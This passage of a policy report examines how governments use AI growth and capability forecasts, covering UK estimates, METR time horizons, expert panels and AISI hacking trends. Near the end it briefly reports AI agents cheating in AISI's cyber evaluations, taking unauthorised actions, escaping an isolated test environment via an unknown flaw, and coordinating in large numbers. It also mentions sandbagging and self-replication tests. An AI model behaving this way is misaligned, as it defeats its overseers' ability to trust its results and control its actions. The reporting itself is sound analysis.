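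Both figures appeared again in March. On the 16th, Lloyd repeated the £55–140 billion range in the Lords. On the 17th, Skills England cited the £400 billion figure in its apprenticeship release. Narayan, who was already minister for AI, was quoted in that release on AI's "potential to grow our economy", but he didn't give a number.

Spencer, the Conservatives' shadow AI minister, tabled a question about the evidence for the £400 billion figure on 9 October 2026. Clifford's footnote had not made Google's role clear, but Narayan's reply on 26 October put it on the parliamentary record. According to UK Parliament, Narayan described the lower range, with its central estimate of £120 billion, as "a more recent assessment" and "hugely uncertain".

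Narayan did not withdraw the £400 billion figure, explain why the two estimates differed so much, or state which one other departments should use, though "more recent" could generously be read to mean that the new range had replaced the old number. According to Stan, Narayan had become Britain's first cabinet-level AI minister in July, and so was well placed to settle the matter.

### Mistakes with the government's own number

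Ministers have also misreported the official estimate. In November 2025 Lloyd linked the £55–140 billion to an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of productivity growth, as the OECD's research does. By March 2026 ministers were pairing the same estimate with 1.4 to 2.7 points a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Small Businesses* (2026). Under the government's published equations, those higher percentages would give roughly £210–320 billion, not £55–140 billion.

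*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* gives the right percentages but dates the £140 billion gain to 2035 instead of 2030, the year in the government's model. Narayan credited the gain to "AI adoption and data investment", although the technology department had attributed it to AI adoption alone.

Officials can be careless with a number whoever produced it, and not all of their errors make AI look more valuable. Reeves's error made it look less valuable. The important difference is that outsiders can catch these errors, because the government published its equations.

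Those equations also partly support the £400 billion estimate. If the economy keeps growing at its forecast rate, the government's most optimistic scenario produces a gain of about £410 billion in 2034, four years later than Public First estimated. A defender of Public First could fairly argue that its estimate was too early rather than absurd. But a four-year delay matters a lot to a government planning its spending, and Public First did not present the figure as a best case.

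In 2026, another figure of about £400 billion appeared, which would look identical to Public First's in a headline. It is the lower end of BCG's ten-year range, for broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools.

### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's 2025 AI strategy puts the gain from generative AI at $76 billion by 2038 and gives the source as "Microsoft, 2024". Accenture did the analysis for Microsoft. The citation names the AI company behind the number but not the consultants who calculated it, which is almost the reverse of the British citation and more helpful for spotting a conflict of interest. New Zealand's economy was worth a little over $400 billion in 2024, so the forecast gain is nearly a fifth of it. Relative to the size of the economy, that is roughly comparable to Google's figure for Britain, though the New Zealand forecast runs eight years longer.

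Australia has both an industry estimate and an independent one. In 2023 Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, a trade body, estimated that generative AI could add $45–115 billion a year by 2030. Two years later the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, put the likely gain in labour productivity at about 4.3% over a decade, or some $116 billion. As in Britain, the estimates differ largely in timing, since the top of the industry range nearly matches the commission's figure but would be reached about five years sooner.

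### Company data in the new British documents

The government moved further towards its own estimate in June 2026, in its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans*. The champions are eight people whom ministers appointed to draw up adoption plans for industries such as life sciences and advanced manufacturing. Clifford had proposed champions like these in one of the three recommendations directly below the sentence containing the £400 billion figure, and the policy continued after that figure fell out of use.

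The response opens with the £55–140 billion range. One footnote cites the OECD paper, and another cites the government's method for converting the OECD's percentages into pounds. These footnotes are much better than the Action Plan's footnote because readers can tell which part of the estimate came from the OECD and which part British officials added.

Officials still took some numbers from AI companies, placing Britain in the top 10–15 countries for individual use of AI "according to Anthropic and Microsoft". For business use, they relied on official statistics from Eurostat and Britain's Office for National Statistics.

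One good reason to use company data here is that AI companies can see how people use their products almost immediately, while official surveys take months. The ranking also measures current use and involves no forecast, and a company has much less to gain from moving Britain up a ranking than from exaggerating AI's value. Incomplete coverage is a more likely problem, because Anthropic's index is based on the use of Claude and could rank a country too low if most people there prefer another chatbot. Citing a second company helps reduce this problem.

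Ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7, the group of large rich democracies. The rankings could become a bigger problem if ministers use the companies' indexes to judge whether they have met that goal, because a change in how Anthropic or Microsoft counts users could then make the policy look like a success or a failure.

The government is also arranging to get more data from companies, which have committed to sharing it to help shape policy. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Acemoglu, will chair a new AI Economics Institute to track AI's effects on jobs and growth. Having an outside economist work with companies' raw data is clearly better than having officials quote companies' conclusions, as long as the institute is free to publish results the companies dislike.

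### What the figures helped to justify

British officials used the two estimates to argue for very similar policies.

| Source and date | Figure | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, January 2025 | £400bn | Help for businesses adopting AI, including sector champions |
| UK government, October 2025 | up to £400bn | Three AI skills tools for employers |
| UK Parliament, November 2025 | £55–140bn | A scheme for testing AI products that existing rules hold back |
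| UK government, January 2026 | up to £140bn | Free courses for 10 million workers |
| UK government, March 2026 | £400bn | A new AI apprenticeship |
| UK government, June 2026 | £55–140bn | Over £200m for skills, local communities and industry |

When the government launched its training programme, the announcement included Weinstein's £400 billion figure and the target was 7.5 million workers. Seven months later, the government's own text put AI's potential at no more than £140 billion, yet the target rose to 10 million. If ministers had based the size of the programme on the forecast, a smaller forecast should have led them to lower the target, or at least explain the increase. More likely, they had already decided they wanted the training and used whichever figure was available to promote it.

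The £400 billion figure could still do harm, because such a large number can shape what ministers want, and press releases would not record that influence. Clifford wrote that it was "hard to imagine" Britain achieving the fastest sustained growth in the G7 without embracing AI. A minister who believed this might support almost any policy expected to speed up adoption.

Some of the plan's recommendations resemble what Google asked for in 2023. Google wanted more public computing power for researchers, and Clifford recommended expanding it at least twentyfold. Google wanted regulators to pay more attention to the benefits of new technology, and Clifford wanted them to report every year on how they had enabled innovation. Both ideas were popular well beyond Google, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Clifford also recommended things that a large American supplier had little reason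 to request, such as avoiding dependence on a single hardware provider and building British competitors at the frontier of AI.

The plan's passages on regulation are the most relevant to AI's dangers. Clifford suggested that if regulators remained too cautious, the government should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could license trials of AI products, overriding a sector's rules, and would take on the liability if something went wrong. The £400 billion figure appears in a different part of the plan, and Clifford did not cite it to support this idea.

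The government's own estimate is more directly connected to regulation. Lloyd gave the Lords the £55–140 billion figure when asked about the AI Growth Lab, the testing scheme in the table, and then said that lifting "unnecessary legal barriers" could be worth billions. Lloyd also said that firms in an earlier scheme for financial companies had received 6.6 times as much investment as firms outside it. That comparison is weak because regulators are likely to pick promising firms for a trial, and those firms would have attracted more investment anyway.

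These documents show little sign that the growth forecasts made ministers abandon AI safety. Clifford recommended expanding AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. A year later, in the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), ministers listed £240 million for the institute among their achievements and described safe and trusted AI as "a precondition for growth".

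None of the announcements in the table compares its forecast with an estimate of harm. Clifford came closest when he wrote that the risks of investing and preparing too little "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". His plan contains no numbers to support this, and the passage compares only the risk of Britain missing out on AI with the risk of spending too much on it, leaving out accidents and misuse.

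An estimate that included a possible harm was available on the day the government's AI Action Plan came out. In IPPR's *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), Carsten Jung, the think tank's head of AI, summarised its earlier research on two possible outcomes. Britain could lose eight million jobs with no gain in GDP, or lose no jobs and gain up to £306 billion a year. Jung welcomed the plan and thought policy could steer the country towards the better outcome.

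IPPR's figures cover only jobs, so a minister could not use them to decide how much to spend on preventing a cyberattack. The government acknowledged the threat to jobs, and in January 2026 it set up a unit to study AI's effect on work. But for the safety-rule test described earlier, ministers had a published figure for *B*, the benefit of AI, and none for *D*, the damage from a serious accident.

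## How are forecasts of AI capability made, and who pays for them?

Officials need a capability forecast, rather than a growth forecast, to estimate when AI will be able to cause serious damage. A few small nonprofits produce many of the detailed public ones. Some forecasters extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, or in the computing power that companies use to build it. Others survey experts, or rely on the judgement of people inside AI companies, who see new models before the public does.

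### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes about an hour. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

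The researchers first worked out how long each task takes. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. The researchers then took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. They had to use their own estimates for 21 tasks.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. AI tends to fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to each system's results:

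*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part inside σ is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. This horizon was 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025).

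Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

People easily misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster, so the horizon doesn't mean that an AI system can work unattended for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

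A 50% success rate is also low for many purposes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, though they doubled at almost the same rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A government would need to decide which success rate matters for the danger it has in mind, since an attacker who can try a hundred times doesn't need a reliable tool.

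### Why the doubling time matters so much

To turn the trend into a forecast, take today's horizon *H*₀, the number of months ahead *t* and the doubling time *d*:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The table starts from an invented system with a horizon of two hours.

| Months from now | Horizon if *d* = 8 months | Horizon if *d* = 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 5.7 hours | 10.6 hours |
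| 24 | 16 hours | 56 hours |
| 36 | 45 hours | 294 hours |

With the slower doubling time, the horizon grows 8-fold over 24 months and reaches 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, after 51 months. With the faster one, it grows about 28-fold over 24 months and reaches 167 hours after 32 months.

Over a long forecast, an error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time, *d*, because an error in *d* grows for as long as the forecast runs. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of ten, the true horizons would reach the estimated values in just under two years, given a seven-month doubling time. That is still a long time for a government deciding when to begin a two-year safeguard.

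Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work as their milestone, with a central estimate of mid-2029. The faster trend of 2024–25 would move that date to as early as 2027, but they had little confidence in the trend because it was based on only seven models. The AI Futures Project also had to choose between trends in early 2026, when it cut its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. That was one reason Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder became more than a year earlier.

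### How far the trend applies to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and software can mark the answers. METR's researchers also ran a test using some real repairs to their own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon could therefore correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code.

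This is the method's main weakness, but it may matter less for some dangers than for office work, because a criminal breaking into an unfamiliar network also lacks context. But nobody gives that criminal clear instructions, and the defenders may fight back. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, so the method may estimate the rate of improvement more reliably than the level of ability.

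*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measures the doubling time while models are in the 2-to-30-minute range could overestimate their later progress.

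METR is also running out of long tasks. When it added an early measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A few months earlier, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. So the older measurements look fairly solid, but forecasters most want to extrapolate from the newest ones, which are the least certain.

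### Extending computing power and spending

Epoch AI, by contrast, starts with what companies put into AI. Its main long-range forecast of this kind is *AI in 2030*, the full version of the 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. In its list of clients, Epoch AI gives no price for the work and calls it a "joint report", which leaves it unclear how much Google DeepMind's staff contributed. Epoch says that it aims to charge companies at least what industry consultants would, and that it spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research.

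The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Five more years of fourfold growth would multiply it by about 1,000, which is what Epoch projected for 2030. Fivefold growth would multiply it by about 3,000. Epoch expected the computers needed to train one such model to cost around $200 billion, close to 1% of America's GDP, and to use gigawatts of electricity. To pay for this, AI companies' revenues would have to keep roughly tripling every year.

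To get from computing power to abilities, Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores on each benchmark over time and extended it. On this basis it expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, in 2026 and FrontierMath as early as 2027.

Epoch's forecast assumes that investors keep paying, that chips and power stay available, that governments don't regulate tightly and that extra computing power keeps improving AI. Part of the argument is circular. Epoch expected AI to improve because investment would grow, and expected investment to grow because better AI would be valuable. This reasoning is legitimate because real booms work this way, but a loss of investor confidence would undermine both predictions. Google spends heavily on AI and has an interest in the conclusion that such spending could pay off. Epoch nevertheless listed investor sentiment among the most credible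 reasons for a slowdown.

Forecasts are weakest when they use computing power to predict abilities that AI hasn't yet begun to show. If every model scores zero on a test, forecasters have no trend to extend. Epoch acknowledged this, giving the example of proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help, which AI was doing by 2026. Some dangerous ability could arrive just as abruptly.

Epoch mentioned that people could use the abilities it described for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but wrote that it had "not examined the risks". Officials who start from its projections have to make their own assumptions about risk.

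### Asking experts and trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel consists of computer scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). FRI also surveys the general public for comparison.

The panel's dates are much later than most of those from AI companies. In FRI's spring 2026 survey, published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. But FRI counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the desk-based tasks in every desk-based occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. More than half the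 panel must also agree that this has happened. AI could become dangerous long before it met all those conditions.

Surveys can also give careful planners the early dates they need. Experts thought that if AGI comes this century, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2039.

The main weakness of surveys is that experts may not know much more about the future than the visible trend already shows. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was most of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

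Wording can also make forecasts misleading. For an earlier question, FRI asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, then reported the answers as the probability of that progress. The two can differ because someone who is 70% sure that progress will be slow might predict that nearly the whole panel will call it slow. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out the criticism. FRI then corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

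### Forecasts from inside AI companies

AI companies also publish their own expectations. According to 80,000 Hours, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that if the exponential trend continued, AI would be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. Nolan (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that Google DeepMind's researchers thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and warned in the same paper of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". A ministry could take a risk assumption directly from the DeepMind paper, but not from the report that the company commissioned from Epoch.

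Insiders at AI companies know about unreleased models and the pace of their own research, while outsiders mostly see published test scores, revenue and whatever else a company chooses to release, such as surveys of its staff. The AI Futures Project tries to build forecasts from this limited information, though it also has some insider experience because Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on that experience, along with trends, war games and advice from experts. The scenario opens by citing predictions from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years. The year 2027 was the group's single most likely date, and the authors' medians were somewhat later, but readers often took 2027 as the expected date.

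In August 2026 the group adopted a new main method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the speed-up is 2 and the gain is 1. The forecasters assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up at the Automated Coder milestone at 20. At that rate, the gain would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to the required 19.

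Kokotajlo also treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure for the current speed-up, because METR had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives about 44 months. Nearly two years of the forecast therefore depend on how much faster programmers work today, which researchers should seemingly be able to measure.

One reason for choosing a higher figure was that Anthropic's employees reported a 4x speed-up in April 2026, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. These surveys are weak evidence. The first figure is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a different kind of average. In a randomised trial, which METR's *Why donate?* summarises, experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI helped them. The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff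 probably overestimate too, but replies that a constant bias wouldn't change how quickly the gain doubles. That is true if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, but a change in the respondents or the type of average could still produce apparent growth that isn't real.

The group was encouraged that its three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue, gave similar dates. This agreement is a weak check, even if the forecasters were careful, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without realising it.

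By November the group had better evidence from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. On that basis, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts for an AI able to replace the best human researchers to 2027. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the public version of METR's assessment omits the evidence for one of its central claims, that faster growth in computing power can't explain the acceleration.

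Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A government that uses their dates to justify a slowdown should therefore expect AI capabilities to arrive later than forecast.

### Who pays, and what they want

Philanthropy pays for a large share of this work. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $1.07 million for FRI's expert panel (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). It also gave $6.3 million for general forecasting research, partly to "reduce existential risk" (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting*).

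| Forecaster | Where its money comes from | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Foundations, individual donors, AISI and a small EU AI Office contract | No company money, but free tokens and access to models |
| Epoch AI | Mostly donations, with Coefficient Giving the largest donor, plus paid contracts | Paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic; owns AI stocks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Grants, including at least $7.4 million from Coefficient Giving | Includes AI industry leaders on its panel |
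| AI Futures Project | Donations and grants from donors it doesn't name on its website | Director came from OpenAI; chief operating officer helps manage an AI venture fund |

Forecasts of rapid progress help companies raising capital, philanthropies that worry about catastrophe, and evaluators, who can use them to argue for more testing. A nonprofit's forecast and a company's may therefore both lean towards early dates, so a government can't assume that one will balance out the other.

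Funding doesn't seem to determine forecasters' answers. FRI's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI on a panel that Coefficient Giving helped pay for, and their near-term forecasts turned out too cautious. The funder probably has more influence over which questions forecasters ask. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made the panel grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so the panel was likely to forecast when powerful AI would arrive.

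METR's dependence on companies creates a different problem, because an evaluator that might lose access has a reason to go easy on them. Favoring one model wouldn't much change a trend line drawn through dozens, but gaps in coverage could matter more. When METR updated its measurements in May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It attributes such gaps to limited capacity rather than to the companies. Whatever the cause, leaving out the strongest new models would make progress look slower than it is. Staff also move between METR and the companies, and one of Kwa's co-authors had already left METR for Anthropic when the paper came out.

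The four groups are also not fully independent of one another. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported both METR and Epoch, and METR hired Epoch in 2025 to build a software benchmark. FRI asks its experts to predict METR's time horizons, and the AI Futures Project built its original model on them. If METR's tasks turned out to be a poor guide to real work, several forecasts that seem to confirm one another would be wrong for the same reason.

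## What do official risk assessments and safety institutes rely on?

Government bodies that assess AI's dangers rely mainly on their own tests and on trend data from nonprofits such as METR. They use company forecasts much less than growth strategies do, although they still need AI companies to supply the newest models. The clearest exception is a prediction by the president of the European Commission that her officials later attributed largely to people who sell AI.

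### Von der Leyen's prediction for 2026

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen argued for a more flexible EU budget. Officials had allocated 90% of the current one in advance, and she gave AI as an example of how quickly such plans go out of date. She said that during the last budget negotiations people had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

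The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*. It said it had drawn on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, and it cited four people. Three run companies that gain when people expect a lot from AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montréal who has won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing.

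On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). More than 200 had signed within a week. Their letter, reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories named the three executives but left out Bengio, which made the Commission's evidence look weaker than it was.

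Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human-level reasoning, and some of the coverage also exaggerated this. MLex wrote that she had expected AI to reach that level, and Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described her statement as being about AI that would surpass humans.

Defending von der Leyen's speech, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios". The first point is fair, but the second doesn't fit the speech very well, since von der Leyen gave one date and no alternatives.

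Von der Leyen's comparison with 2050 may also have been misleading. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected AGI in 2050, under a very strict definition. If the older forecast she had in mind was also about full AGI, she was comparing the date for AGI with the date for a much easier milestone.

ICCL also noticed that the Commission's reply listing its sources contained a link to an address associated with ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman that officials had used the chatbot without saying so. An official may have used it only to search for references. But if someone looked for supporting quotations after ICCL's request arrived, the four people named in the reply might not be the sources the speechwriters relied on in May.

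Von der Leyen does not appear to have withdrawn the remark or replied to the scientists. In September 2026 she told the European Parliament that the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. One signatory, Kris Shrishak of ICCL, had warned that AI hype could lead to harmful policies. In this case, belief in rapid progress seems to have made von der Leyen more cautious.

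### Was she right?

AI mostly did approach human reasoning in 2026, and in some fields it went well past most people. In June, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) described AI systems as surpassing experts in certain domains but having persistent weaknesses in others. By October, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on hundreds of open mathematics problems. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is vague enough to fit many outcomes, but the scientists who called the statement "inaccurate" have been proved largely wrong.

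Von der Leyen's critics had a better case about her sources. The executives had a financial interest in the prediction, and she gave her audience no way to check it. She could instead have cited METR's time-horizon trend, which was published two months before her speech with a method anyone could examine. Still, the executives' prediction turned out to be right, and an official who dismissed it in May 2025 because of who made it would have been badly prepared for 2026.

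A wrong prediction in this speech would have done little harm, because a flexible budget also helps with other surprises, such as floods. Other EU plans depend more on the forecast. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) points out that the Commission's AI Continent plan also expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. If AI progress stalled, Europe could be left with expensive data centres it didn't need.

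### How the UK's institute chooses its priorities

AISI says in *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) that it prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes notably worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. The table combines the agenda's six priorities with the evidence in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

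| Priority | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AISI's own hacking tests and advice from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Dual-use science, which could also help someone make a weapon | AISI's question sets and laboratory studies |
| Criminal misuse | AISI's tests of whether models help with crime, and scenarios it drew up with the Home Office and police |
| Autonomous systems | AISI's tests of skills such as self-replication, and talks with AI developers |
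| Societal resilience | Public surveys and data on the tools that AI agents use in finance |
| Human influence | AISI's experiments on persuasion and its surveys |

Most of these priorities rest on measurements of existing models, and none can be traced to a sponsor-funded forecast. In one AISI study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet. In another set of tests, the best models' success rate at simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

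The Trends Report has 37 references. Four are to AI company papers on safeguards or on models that deliberately underperform in tests. Another four are to METR and three are to Epoch AI, for data on trends. AISI warns that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

AISI's work still involves assumptions about the future, and it doesn't always say where they come from. In the agenda, AISI wants methods for controlling AI to remain adequate "as AI capabilities progress towards AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but it gives no date, probability or source for that progress. Preparing for it is reasonable for a safety institute, but it is still an assumption about risk, and outsiders can't tell whether that assumption came from AISI's own analysis or from the views of staff it hired from AI companies.

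Official assessments do use company statements as background. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* starts from the fact that several leading companies aim to build AI that matches or surpasses humans across most cognitive domains. A company's goal shows what it will try to build but provides little evidence about when it will succeed, so AISI sensibly went on to interview experts about the obstacles.

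In the Trends Report, AISI also writes that many experts take seriously the possibility of a catastrophic loss of control over AI. It cites the 2023 declaration signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Sunak asked them about. Many academics with no company to promote also signed it.

In 2024, AISI paid Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about when AI might automate their own work. A government that has to prepare for AI wants an accurate answer to that question. But a safety institute is also easier to fund when danger looks close, so its forecasts need outside checks too.

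### How quickly AI is getting better at hacking

AISI's most influential number is its estimate of how quickly the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete is doubling. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. In the December 2025 report, the length AI could complete at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound on the doubling time.

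By May 2026, AISI had a shorter estimate of the doubling time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts it at 4.7 months since late 2024, at an 80% success rate, a figure AISI had calculated in February. Over two years, a task length that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold, compared with 8-fold if it doubles every eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than the 4.7-month trend predicted.

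The choice of starting date may explain part of the difference. The December chart includes the slower progress of 2023, while the later estimate starts when "reasoning" models, which work through problems step by step, first appeared. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar pattern when it used METR's method with ten security professionals.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
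|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | about 8 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculates it | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The Lyptus figures, which come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, are good evidence that AISI didn't invent the acceleration to make itself look important. They are weaker evidence about real attacks, because all three groups use the same kind of test and could share its flaws.

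AISI acknowledges those flaws. It timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the two newest models almost always solved them, so AISI could no longer measure those models' limits. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out.

AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The limit therefore makes current models look weaker than they are. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast AI seems to be improving. The same month, it found that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which could inflate scores if testers miss it.

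For a more realistic test, AISI has models attack simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The results show that a model can carry out a long attack without help, but not that it could break into a well-defended network such as a bank's.

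### The minister's use of the result

On 7 September 2026 the AI minister reported AISI's result to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He said that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend. Rounding AISI's 4.7 months up to five slightly understates the pace, giving 28-fold growth over two years instead of 34-fold.

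Narayan left out AISI's warnings that the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attacker needs, and that the fitted curve is "not a future prediction". But he described the trend in the past tense, as AISI had, and didn't extend it. This was careful compared with how ministers handled the £400 billion figure. He named the body that ran the tests and the month it published them, so any MP could look up the method.

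The statement was also a response to incidents over the summer, when AI agents took unauthorised actions in tests and development work at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. In one case, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days.

Narayan listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. He also listed £210 million for the cyber security of public services, and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. He didn't tie any of these sums to the doubling time, and they would probably have been the same with a faster or slower trend, at least in the short run. He also didn't estimate what a serious AI accident would cost, so *D* in the safety-rule test still has no value.

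Narayan's most reassuring claim, that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", had the least support, and he cited no test of it. One of the incidents happened at AISI, which employs some of the government's leading specialists in AI security. If AISI can fail to follow best practice, a minister shouldn't assume that ordinary companies will follow it.

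### What still depends on the companies

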